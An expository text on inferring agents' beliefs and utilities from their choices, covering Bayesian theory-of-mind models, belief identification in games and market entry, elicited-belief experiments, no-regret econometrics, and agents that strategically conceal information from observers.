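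Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. The physics of a slower game best explained their actions, as if the players underestimated gravity.

The researchers then built an assistant. When a player fired a thruster, the assistant inferred where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With the assistant, players' rate of successful landings rose significantly, and they crashed less. Players also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that their intended actions were carried out. The average rose from 2.75 without the assistant to 5.25 with it.

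This shows that the inferred physics were useful, but not that the players believed them. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted too slowly might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real laws but plan with simpler ones to save effort. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped the players whatever they believed. A comparison with an assistant that only slowed the craft would have tested this.

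### How people infer beliefs

People often guess what others are thinking by watching how they move. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether these guesses follow the same logic as the methods above.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far space, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns round and goes back to the Korean truck.

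Most people conclude that he liked Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck might be there, even though it never appears in the scene. If he had preferred Korean food, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had preferred Lebanese food, he would have stayed at the second.

It is harder to tell how strongly he believed it, because a weak belief that lunch would be much better would justify the same walk as a strong belief that it would be slightly better.

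Baker and colleagues' model starts with roughly equal weights on a range of beliefs and desires. For each pairing of a belief with a desire, it calculates what the student would see, how he would update his belief, and how likely he would be to take the path he took. It then uses Bayes' rule to reweight the pairs. The final answer depends partly on the starting weights, which raises the question of whether people's answers depend on similar starting weights.

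In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of 73 such scenes and rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs. The researchers compared the average ratings with their model and with three simpler ones:

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
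| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule of thumb based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second and third rows suggest that people take account of both ignorance and effort. The last row gives less support to the full model, because the rule of thumb predicted belief ratings almost as well. However, the researchers had to fit ten weights to people's answers to make the rule work, and its predictions fell mostly into two clumps, with little of the variation in between.

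The second experiment separated the two more clearly. People couldn't see which cart was in each of three places, but they knew that the student preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. They had to work out where the carts were from his path. In one example, he saw what was in the north, walked on to look in the west, and then returned to the north. People overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. He must have found A closed and gone back for B, his second choice, because if he had found C in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east.

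Across 19 such paths, the full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91. The rule of thumb's was 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. So the observers reasoned back from the student's path to what he must have seen, rather than only associating movement with desire.

These experiments measure agreement between a model and people's judgements. The student was a triangle on a screen, so he had no real beliefs to compare those judgements with. The researchers also left out five scenes in which no rational student would have taken the path shown. The results are good evidence that people treat others as roughly rational, but they don't show how often that assumption is correct.

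### Automating the model

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) shows how an observer can make such inferences one action at a time. The observer lists every combination of a goal and a starting state and gives each one a weight. After each action, the observer multiplies each weight by the chance that an agent with that goal, in that situation, would have taken it. This is close to the inverse filter, with the goal as an extra unknown. To keep the list manageable, the paper assumes that the agent sees everything and only the observer is uncertain about the state.

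Somebody still has to decide what goes on the list, which is easy with three food trucks but hard in a kitchen. *MMToM-QA* (2024) is a set of test questions about people looking for things at home. In one type, a person walks past a container without opening it, fails to find what they want elsewhere, and still doesn't go back. If they are looking for the item the question mentions, this suggests that they don't think it is in the container.

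Given a story and a question, *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which unknowns matter, such as a person's goal or what they saw. The language model also proposes a few possible values for each unknown and estimates how likely each step would be. Researchers used to do this work by hand. The system then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another unknown or looks further back in the story.

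In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she still thinks they are fresh. The system's first attempt considered only the condition of the roses, what Kavya might have seen and what she believed, and it gave a 50% chance to each answer. It then added her goal and her action. Somebody who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so Kavya probably thinks they are fresh.

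Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM scored 81% on average. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, scored 63% when it answered the questions directly. The gap was wider on *MMToM-QA*, where AutoToM scored 76% and GPT-4o scored 44%. Models that researchers specified by hand averaged 83%, so automating the specification lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may gain less from the extra structure.

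AutoToM covers more situations, since the same system can deal with roses, kitchens and conversations, but the observer's assumptions now come from a language model. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities, misjudges the likelihoods of similar ones, or leaves out an unknown that matters. The system chooses between candidate models by how certain their answers are, minus a penalty for complexity, so it can settle on a wrong model that happens to give a confident answer. For instance, if it overlooked the possibility that Kavya was making a display of damaged flowers, its score would not reveal the omission.

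## Beliefs about other players in a game

An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to predict the weather. In a game, the state the agent is unsure of includes what the other players will do, and they may be trying to predict what the agent will do.

Suppose two friends, Ruth and Colin, lose each other at a festival and have no phone signal. Each can wait at the food stalls (A) or at the car park (B). Their utilities are the same:

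| | The other goes to A | The other goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 3 | 0 |
| Go to B | 0 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability Ruth gives to Colin going to the food stalls (A). Going to A is worth 3*q* to her and going to B is worth 1 − *q*, so A is her best response when *q* is at least 25%. An observer who sees her at A can conclude that she thought Colin was at least 25% likely to go there.

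That conclusion holds even if Colin is at the car park. His absence shows that she was unlucky or wrong, but it doesn't change what she must have believed when she set off. He may also have chosen well given his own beliefs, if he thought there was at most a 25% chance that she would go to the stalls.

So far this is the same calculation as in the umbrella example. But in a game, the observer can often see how the other players behave, and economists usually use that behaviour to fill in the missing beliefs.

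### What the equilibrium assumption adds

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to what the others do. An observer who assumes equilibrium therefore assumes that each player's beliefs about the others are correct, including how often the others choose each action if their choices vary.

A burger chain is deciding whether to open a store in each of many towns. Its profit in a town depends on whether a rival chain also opens there. It must pay a setup cost, which only the chain knows and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The chain opens if its expected profit before the setup cost is at least equal to that cost. A chain that expects a profit of 3 therefore opens in 30% of towns, so an observer can work out the expected profit from how often it opens.

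That expected profit is

profit if alone − (loss from competition × believed chance that the rival opens).

For each kind of town, the observer has one equation with three unknowns. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, counts the same number of equations and unknowns for a game between two firms with two options each. More rivals add more unknowns. If four rivals may each open or stay out, there are 16 combinations, so the chain's belief can contain 15 independent probabilities, but the observer still sees only one opening rate.

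Suppose the rival opens in 80% of towns near its existing stores and in 20% of towns far from them, because distant stores are expensive for it to supply. The chain opens in 10% of the near towns and 50% of the far ones, so its expected profits are 1 and 5. An observer who assumes equilibrium uses 80% and 20% as the chain's beliefs. If profits are otherwise the same in both kinds of town, two unknowns remain:

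- near: profit if alone − 0.8 × loss = 1
- far: profit if alone − 0.2 × loss = 5

The solution is a profit of about 6.3 if alone and a loss of about 6.7 from competition. The assumption is popular because it lets the observer find the payoffs without seeing any accounts.

But suppose the chain's managers are right about the near towns and overestimate the chance that the rival opens in far ones, putting it at 40%. The true figures could then be a profit of 9 if alone and a loss of 10 from competition, since 9 − 8 = 1 and 9 − 4 = 5. The observer has underestimated the loss by a third. The chain's belief fell by 40 percentage points between near and far towns, but the observer thought it fell by 60 and so concluded that each point reduced profit by less than it did.

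The observer's forecasts would be wrong too. If the managers learned the truth about the far towns, they would expect a profit of 7 there and open in 70% of them. The observer, who thinks they already know, would expect no change. If the managers had overreacted to distance instead, the observer would have overestimated the loss from competition.

### Finding beliefs without assuming equilibrium

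If the observer has the chain's accounts and knows the true profits, it can solve for the chain's belief directly. In far towns, 9 − 10*b* = 5, so the chain thinks the rival will open with probability *b* = 40%. The actual probability is 20%, so the observer can reject equilibrium. But Aguirregabiria notes that data on firms' costs are rare. Data on prices and sales are more common, and from these the observer might learn that competition reduces revenue by 10, but not what the chain's costs are. If costs don't depend on the rival, the observer can then infer that the belief fell by 40 percentage points, but not where it started.

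An observer who doesn't know either firm's profits can still test the chain's beliefs if some factor affects the rival's profit but not the chain's. In this example, the factor is a town's distance from the rival's existing stores. If the chain behaves differently in towns near those stores than in towns far from them, it must expect the rival's behaviour to differ between them as well.

The test needs three distances. Suppose that in towns at a middle distance the rival opens 60% of the time and the chain 30%:

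| Distance from the rival's stores | Rival opens | Chain opens |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 10% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% |
| Far | 20% | 50% |

The chain's opening rate rises by 20 points from near to middle towns and by 40 from near to far towns. Each rise equals the fall in the chain's belief that its rival will open, multiplied by the same unknown loss, so dividing one rise by the other cancels the loss. Half the total fall in the chain's belief must therefore happen between near and middle towns. But only a third of the fall in the rival's actual opening rate happens there (20 points out of 60), so the chain is wrong about at least one kind of town.

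A chain can pass this test even if its beliefs are wrong at every distance. For example, if it put the rival's chances at 65% for near, 55% for middle and 35% for far, a third of the fall would come between near and middle, as in reality. An underreaction that is equally strong at every distance is indistinguishable from a smaller loss from competition.

The method needs a variable that changes what the chain expects of its rival without directly changing the chain's own profit. Aguirregabiria suggests wages or other input prices that differ between firms. A change in customer demand does not work, because it alters both the chain's own profit and what the chain expects of its rival. Timothy Bresnahan had used such changes in 1982 to work out how fiercely firms compete, but his method holds each firm's expectation about its rival's response constant when demand changes. Distance could also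 fail, for instance if people near the rival's stores have already become loyal to it, because the chain would then earn less in nearby towns whatever it believed.

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) applies this approach to McDonald's and Burger King in the UK, treating them as chains that also consider how a new store will affect their later profits. The special variable is the rival's network of stores in the previous year. Moving from a test to estimates requires knowing the beliefs in some places. The working-paper version assumes that each chain was right about markets close to its rival's stores and might be wrong about those further away. In the example, if the chain is right about near and middle towns, a 20-point fall in belief raises expected profit by 2. The loss from competition is then 10, the profit if alone is 9, and the belief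 about far towns is 40%.

The study found significant evidence that the chains' beliefs were biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effect of competition much too small, as it did in the example. The evidence that bias exists is stronger than the estimate of its size, because the estimates depend on the assumption that the chains are right about nearby markets, while the test for bias does not.

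Firms seem especially likely to misjudge one another when a market is new or its rules have just changed. Aguirregabiria cites studies that found biased beliefs after reforms to electricity markets in Britain and Texas and to liquor sales in Washington State, as well as research linking the education of managers at US telephone companies to their decisions about which markets to enter.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can create the special variable. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, keep one player's payoffs fixed and vary the other's. At the festival, suppose Colin now needs something from the car, so that meeting at the car park is worth 9 to him instead of 1. Ruth's utilities haven't changed. If she used to go to the stalls and now goes to the car park, her belief that he will choose the stalls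 must have fallen from at least 25% to at most 25%. (This assumes that she isn't going there as a favour to him.)

Aguirregabiria and Xie reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people predicted one another well in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In coordination games, people expected too much coordination when it was difficult and too little when it was easy. Like the burger chain, they adjusted their beliefs less than the situation called for.

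### Asking players what they expect

Experimenters can also ask players what they expect and check whether their choices fit. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play a game 60 times, each with the same opponent. Before every round, the students reported how likely each of the opponent's two actions was, and a scoring rule paid them for accuracy. The first player's payoffs were:

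| | Opponent picks Green | Opponent picks Red |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Green | 6 | 3 |
| Pick Red | 3 | 5 |

Green is the best response if the chance of Green is at least 40%. The second player faced the same threshold but wanted to pick Red above it.

The students' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time. When researchers had no reports of players' beliefs, they had usually assumed that players expect the opponent to repeat the last action, or to choose each action as often as in the past. The students' choices fitted each of these assumptions only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Stated beliefs changed sharply from round to round, whereas the average of past play soon becomes stable, and the two differed by about 25 percentage points on average. An observer who relied on either assumption would have got most of these students'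 beliefs badly wrong.

The students would have earned slightly more from the prediction task, $4.43 instead of $4.26, if they had reported the average of the opponent's past choices. They may have trusted their hunches too much. They may also have picked a colour first and then reported a belief to justify it, in which case the 75% would overstate how far beliefs guided their choices. Nyarko and Schotter argue that the students weren't secretly responding to the opponent's past average, because the students' choices often didn't fit it, but this doesn't rule out other ways of choosing first and justifying later.

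In other experiments, people's actions fit their stated beliefs less well. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games once each, with three actions per player. On average, people failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found that people best responded to their stated beliefs 67% of the time in ten games of the same size. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list best-response rates from seven studies, the highest being 89% in a study by Manski and Neri, and found a rate of about 68% in their own experiment with four options.

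These rates are hard to compare directly, because random choices succeed half the time with two actions and only a quarter of the time with four. One way to adjust for this is to suppose that some choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random:

| Study | Actions | Best-response rate | Rate if choices were random | Share of choices that follow beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
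| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since real mistakes aren't random. Still, it suggests that an observer who infers a player's belief from a single choice in such a game will often infer one the player would deny.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the gap between players' actions and their reported beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used a statistical model that allowed for noisy decisions, and still rejected the hypothesis that the actions and reports came from the same beliefs. The reports showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions. For example, a player might act as if the opponent chose at random but, when asked, predict that the opponent will respond strategically. *Investigating the failure to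 best respond in experimental games* (2019) guided people through their values and beliefs before they chose. Only just over half of their choices were best responses, and allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

Wolff and Folli propose that many people have no settled belief to report. Someone betting on a football match may put their team's chances at 60% in conversation and 33% on the way home, without hearing any news in between. If people draw a fresh estimate from a range each time they need one, they may act on one number and report another. Wolff and Folli asked participants for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, and the answers often differed. Choices matched reports less often when people were more uncertain about their beliefs.

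If that is right, an observer who finds a mismatch shouldn't ask which of the two numbers was the real belief. Ruth might think Colin's chance of going to the stalls is anywhere from 10% to 50%, and go to whichever place suits the number that comes to mind. Observing many of her choices would then show how often that number is above 25%, which tells the observer something about the whole range.

Researchers disagree about whether players' stated beliefs or beliefs inferred from past play better predict their choices. Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that beliefs estimated from opponents' past actions can predict a player's choices better than stated beliefs do, the opposite of Nyarko and Schotter's result. They also found that paying players for reports with a scoring rule could change how they played, though only in early rounds and for players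 with very lopsided payoffs. Nyarko and Schotter saw no such effect, but the payoffs in their game were far from lopsided, so the two findings may be compatible.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Ruth's choice of the stalls shows that she gave Colin at least a 25% chance of going there, but not why. She may have thought he would choose at random, remembered that he was hungry, or thought he would expect her there. Her choice depends on a belief about his belief only in the last case.

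To learn about that second-order belief, the observer must assume that Ruth knows Colin's utilities and thinks he is rational. A rational Colin would go to the stalls only if he thought Ruth was at least 25% likely to go there. Ruth must therefore think it at least 25% likely that Colin gives her at least a 25% chance of going. To go a level further, the observer must also assume that Ruth thinks Colin thinks she is rational, and each extra level needs another such assumption.

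Each higher level also leaves more to infer. Ruth's belief about Colin's action is a single number, but her belief about his belief is a probability for every number he might have in mind. She might be 30% sure that he gives her a 90% chance and 70% sure that he gives her a 10% chance, or she might be certain that he gives her a 50% chance. She would go to the stalls in both cases.

Level-*k* models make the problem manageable by allowing only a few patterns of belief. A level-0 player behaves in some fixed way, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects them to be at level 1, and so on. At the festival, the model doesn't help the observer, because players at every level above 0 go to the stalls. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, the first player picks Green at level 1 and Red at levels 2 and 3, so a choice of Red rules out level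 1 but not level 2 or 3. These results depend on how the observer assumes a level-0 player behaves.

In *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (2001), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked people directly what they thought their opponents believed about them. But an experimenter who pays for accurate answers can check those answers only against the beliefs the opponents report, and the opponents may not act on those beliefs.

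Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, studied a simulated search-and-rescue team whose members don't know one another's goals and learn about them by watching. The observer starts with a short list of goals each member might have and updates the probability of each goal as the team acts. It then uses these probabilities in place of the teammates' actual beliefs about each other to infer each member's rewards. The method could recover the true rewards, but its success depended heavily on which goals were on the list.

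### Assuming only that players have few regrets

Another approach avoids beliefs altogether. The observer assumes that the player did about as well as it could have with any one fixed action, rather than that it predicted the other players correctly. The player's regret is how much more it would have gained on average by always using the single action that was best in hindsight. Many simple learning methods make this regret small over time, even if the player starts out knowing nothing about its opponents.

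Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this assumption to infer what a click is worth to companies that advertise on search pages. The companies bid for each click, and higher bids tend to win better positions and more clicks. The observer can replay the recorded auctions to see what a different bid would have achieved. Suppose the daily averages for one advertiser are:

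| | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual bids | 100 | 100 |
| Always a higher bid | 150 | 250 |
| Always a lower bid | 60 | 40 |

If the advertiser has no regret about passing up either bid, its choice limits what a click can be worth to it. The higher bid would have bought 50 more clicks for an extra 150, so a click is worth at most 3. The lower bid would have cut spending by 60 but lost 40 clicks, so a click is worth at least 1.5. If the advertiser could have regret of up to 10 a day, the range widens to between 1.25 and 3.2.

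The observer usually doesn't know how much regret to allow, so Nekipelov and colleagues find every pair of value and regret that fits the bids. They call these pairs the rationalizable set. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that each alternative bid adds one linear inequality that the pairs must satisfy. The pair with the least regret gives a single estimate. If the lower bid would instead have won 80 clicks for 20, a click would have to be worth at least 4 and at most 3, so no value fits with zero regret. The smallest regret that fits is about 14, with a value of about 3.3.

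In Microsoft's auction data, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers typically bid well below their estimated values, commonly by as much as 40%. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings but much more on most of them, which suggests that advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings and that an observer who assumed equilibrium would have misread the bids.

Nobody knows the true values in Microsoft's data, so *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested the method on 120 bidders whose values the experimenters had set. For all but one bidder, a single value had the least regret. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods, although people with low values tended to bid too much, which made their values look higher than they were.

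Low regret is a weak condition, so an observer can infer little from it about what a player believed. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, and the agent wins by matching. An agent that always plays heads wins half the time. It has no regret because always playing tails would have done no better, but an agent that had noticed the pattern would have won every round. The observer can use the method to infer what the agent wants. To infer what the agent expected, the observer has to treat what the agent wants as known, return to the individual choices, and again assume that each was a best response.

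### When players share a signal

A correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium because it lets players respond to a common signal, such as a traffic light. Each player must do at least as well by following the signal as by ignoring it, if the others follow it.

Suppose an observer watches Ruth and Colin at 100 festivals. They both go to the stalls 45 times and both go to the car park 45 times. The other 10 times they miss each other, with Ruth at the stalls for five and at the car park for five. Colin goes to the stalls half the time overall. If Ruth always believed there was a 50% chance he was there, she should always go to the stalls, since she needs only 25%. But she goes to the car park 50 times, and Colin is at the stalls on only five of those occasions. If she has some signal, such as whether it is raining, her belief on those occasions could be 10%, which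 would make the car park the right choice. As with the agent judging dots on a screen, the observer can find her average belief for each choice without seeing the signal.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, use correlated equilibrium to predict behaviour when the players' utilities are unknown. They assume that each utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and cost, and they consider every possible set of weights. Their prediction must leave the players with no more regret than the observed behaviour does, whatever the true weights are. Many predictions usually meet this condition, so they choose the most random one to avoid adding patterns that the data don't support.

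This gives the observer a cautious forecast without explaining what the players want or believe. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, do search for particular payoffs, and treat the search as a contest. One side picks payoffs that make the observed behaviour as close to an equilibrium as possible, and the other looks for the changes of action that would benefit the players most. Finding an equilibrium from known payoffs can be very hard, but here the observer already knows the behaviour and has to find the payoffs. For a large class of games, each player's regret is then a convex function of the unknown payoffs, and the search takes only polynomial time. Swapping the known and the unknown in this way also made the single-agent problem easier.

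Goktas and colleagues' approach predicted electricity prices in Spain better than ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates from past prices. As with the burger chain, though, a model with the wrong payoffs and the wrong beliefs can match behaviour well until somebody's beliefs change.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001) that in some games the players can't learn what to expect from each other, even if they are perfectly rational and play for ever. These games are close to matching pennies, and neither player knows the other's exact payoffs. The usual defence of equilibrium, that experienced players learn what to expect, therefore fails in these games.

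In Nyarko and Schotter's game, both players can predict each other correctly only if each chooses randomly between Green and Red, in exactly the proportions that leave the other indifferent. If the first player thinks her opponent will pick Green with a probability of more than 40%, she picks Green for certain. An opponent who predicts that will pick Red, which makes her prediction wrong. If she thinks the probability is less than 40%, she picks Red, her opponent picks Green, and she is wrong again.

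Suppose her payoff when both pick Green is 6.1 instead of 6, and her opponent doesn't know this. To keep her indifferent, he would have to pick Green 39.2% of the time instead of 40%. Even if he knew her payoff, he would have no reason to prefer one proportion to another, because he is indifferent between his own options.

A player could try to work out his opponent's payoffs by watching her, but he has to act while he watches, and she is watching him too. His actions may change what she does next and so make his prediction wrong. Foster and Young showed that whatever rule the players use to learn, some of their predictions remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

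The result relies on payoffs that stay fixed and on players who optimise exactly. It doesn't apply to the burger chains, because their setup costs vary from town to town. Each chain can make a definite choice in every town and still be unpredictable to its rival, so neither has to be exactly indifferent. But where Foster and Young's conditions hold, an observer can't substitute observed frequencies for the players' beliefs just because the players have long experience, or conclude from persistent errors that they are irrational. The observer can still infer from a choice of Green that the first player thought Green at least 40% likely in that round.

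## Agents who know that they are being read

Ruth and Colin each tried to predict the other while the observer only watched. Often the observer is a player too, because it will act on what it infers and its actions will affect the agent. The agent then has a reason to choose its own actions partly for the impression they give.

Suppose a walker on a six-day holiday thinks rain is 75% likely every day. Getting wet costs it 4, as before, so an umbrella is worth 3 a day to it. The stallholder asks for 2 on the first day, then sets one price for the other five days based on whether the walker hires. If it hires, she assumes it is a worried customer and charges 2.9. If it refuses, she assumes it is a relaxed one, who thinks rain is 30% likely and would pay at most 1.2, and she charges 1.1.

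| | Gain on day 1 | Gain on days 2 to 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire at 2 | 1 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse at 2 | 0 | 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 | 9.5 |

The worried walker therefore refuses, risks one soaking, and hires cheaply for the rest of the week. If the stallholder works out the consistent set in the usual way, she will place the walker's belief between 27.5% and 50%, because the walker refused at 2 and hired at 1.1. The true figure is 75%, but the stallholder sees no sign of a mistake because the set isn't empty.

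The walker has still optimised, but for a larger objective:

expected utility of the action + expected benefit from what the observer concludes.

A method that leaves out the second term attributes that term's effects to the belief or the utility. Observing more days at a price of 1.1 won't correct the mistake, because both kinds of walker hire an umbrella at that price. On the last day, the worried walker has no reason to pretend and would pay up to 3, but by then the stallholder has no more umbrellas to offer it.

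### When different agents act alike

Game theorists say that agents with different beliefs or utilities are of different types. Types pool when they act alike, so that an observer can't infer the type from the action. They separate when each type acts differently, which lets the observer identify it. In the example, the worried walker and the relaxed walker pool because both refuse at 2.

Pooling can persist even if the stallholder understands it perfectly. Suppose she knows that a third of walkers are worried and that all of them will refuse at 2. She then learns nothing from a refusal, and still thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the walker is worried. Charging 2.9 would bring in 0.97 a day on average, while charging 1.1 brings in 1.1, so she charges 1.1.

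If half of all walkers are worried, this arrangement no longer works. Charging 2.9 after a refusal would now bring in 1.45 a day, so the stallholder would keep charging it and a worried walker would gain nothing by refusing. But if every worried walker hired, only relaxed walkers would refuse. The stallholder would then offer the low price after a refusal, so the worried would want to refuse again. Worried walkers therefore refuse at random, about 61% of the time, which leaves the stallholder indifferent between her two prices. She charges the low price after about one refusal in nine, which leaves worried walkers indifferent between hiring and refusing.

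About 19% of walkers now hire, and the stallholder is certain that they are worried. The other 81% refuse, and she puts the chance that each of them is worried at 38%. Weighted by these shares, her beliefs average to the 50% she started with. This is always true of a correct observer, so an agent can choose how widely the observer's beliefs spread but can't change their average.

### How much to give away

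In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of its private information an agent should reveal when it plays against the same opponent many times. They did the work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

In their model, chance picks one of two games, A or B, and tells only the agent which. The agent and the observer then play that game repeatedly. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent gains the observer loses. The observer sees the agent's actions but not the payoffs. Let *p* now be the observer's probability that the game is A, and let *u*(*p*) be the average payoff the agent can guarantee if it plays as if it too had only the probability *p*.

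In the simplest case, the agent chooses Top or Bottom while the observer chooses Left or Right. The agent wins 1 in game A if the choices are Top and Left, and in game B if they are Bottom and Right. Otherwise it wins 0.

When *p* = 1/2, an agent that uses its knowledge plays Top in game A and Bottom in game B, and wins half the time in the first round, whatever the observer does. But the observer can then tell from the agent's move which game it is, so it plays Right in game A or Left in game B from then on, and the agent never wins again. An agent that ignores its knowledge can play Top with probability 1 − *p*. It then wins with probability *p*(1 − *p*) whether the observer plays Left or Right, and no other mixture guarantees more, so *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* = 1/2, this agent wins a quarter of the time in every round, so over a long game it can expect more wins than the agent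 that uses its knowledge.

Revealing a little information doesn't help the agent here. If its play moved the observer to a belief of 1/4 or 3/4, with equal chances, the agent could then guarantee 3/16 in either case, which is less than the 1/4 it can guarantee by revealing nothing. The graph of *p*(1 − *p*) is a dome, so the average of two points on it is always below the dome, and the agent therefore reveals nothing.

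If the agent instead loses 1 wherever it used to win 1, ignoring its knowledge gives it *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), a loss of 1/4 per round at *p* = 1/2. But it can avoid every loss by playing Bottom in game A and Top in game B. This reveals the game to the observer, who can do nothing with the information. The graph of *u* is now a bowl, highest at its two ends, where the observer is certain which game is being played, so the agent reveals everything.

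The standard example of partial revelation gives the observer a third option. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the agent ignores its knowledge at *p* = 1/2, the observer plays Right, where either row gives the agent 0 on average, so *u*(1/2) = 0. If the agent reveals the game, the observer plays Middle in A or Left in B, and the agent again gets 0. But at *p* = 3/4, Top gives the agent an average of 3 against Left and 1 against either Middle or Right, so *u*(3/4) = 1. By symmetry, *u*(1/4) = 1, where the agent plays Bottom.

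So the agent would like the observer to put the probability of game A at 1/4 or 3/4, and it can arrange this by choosing its row at random. In game A it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in game B it reverses these probabilities. It then plays the same row for the rest of the game. The observer knows that Top is three times as likely in game A as in game B, so seeing Top raises the observer's probability for game A from 1/2 to 3/4, and seeing Bottom lowers it to 1/4. The agent gets an average of at least 1 per round either way.

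The general answer is the concavification of *u*, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below *u*. It looks like a string stretched over the top of the graph. In the last example, the string is flat at a height of 1 from *p* = 1/4 to *p* = 3/4. The agent can reach any point on the string by splitting the observer's belief between the points where the string touches the graph. It can't do better in the long run, because once it stops giving away information, it gets at most *u* at whatever belief the observer has reached, and the beliefs the observer might reach must average to the starting *p*. In a game of *T* rounds, the most the agent can gain per round above the string shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*.

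The observer in this example isn't deceived if it knows how the agent randomises, because when it assigns game A a probability of 3/4, the game is A three times out of four. But the theorem depends on the players having exactly opposed interests. The stallholder and the walker don't have exactly opposed interests, because a missed hire can leave both worse off.

### Hiding a utility at a small loss

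An agent facing a less sophisticated observer can do more than limit what its behaviour reveals. *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers the drone example from the radar's side. In that example, a moving target applies Afriat's theorem to the radar's responses, treating its own manoeuvres as prices. A target that works out the radar's utility can predict the radar's behaviour and jam it.

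The radar's defence depends on the margin by which its true utility satisfies Afriat's inequalities. If the margin is large in all of them, the true utility is well inside the set that the target reconstructs, and the target is likely to guess something close to it. The radar therefore chooses, from the responses that leave a small margin, those that reduce its utility the least.

A small example shows why this can require little sacrifice. Suppose a radar divides a budget of 1 between two kinds of measurement, *x* and *y*, and its utility is √*x* + √*y*. Under the first manoeuvre, each unit of *x* uses 1 unit of the budget and each unit of *y* uses 2. Under the second, these rates are reversed, so the radar swaps the amounts of *x* and *y* it chooses.

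| Response to the first manoeuvre | Cost of the other response at these prices | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.67, *y* = 0.17 | 1.50 | 0 |
| *x* = 0.50, *y* = 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| *x* = 0.33, *y* = 0.33 | 1.00 | 5.7% |

The room in the inequality is proportional to the amount by which the other response exceeds the budget of 1. The radar loses 1.4% of its utility if it halves that room and 5.7% if it removes it. The slope of the utility is zero at the best choice, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the deviation, and small deviations lose almost no utility. In the last row, the radar ignores the prices. Its responses then perfectly fit an agent that needs equal amounts of *x* and *y* and won't trade one for the other, although the radar's actual preferences are nothing like that.

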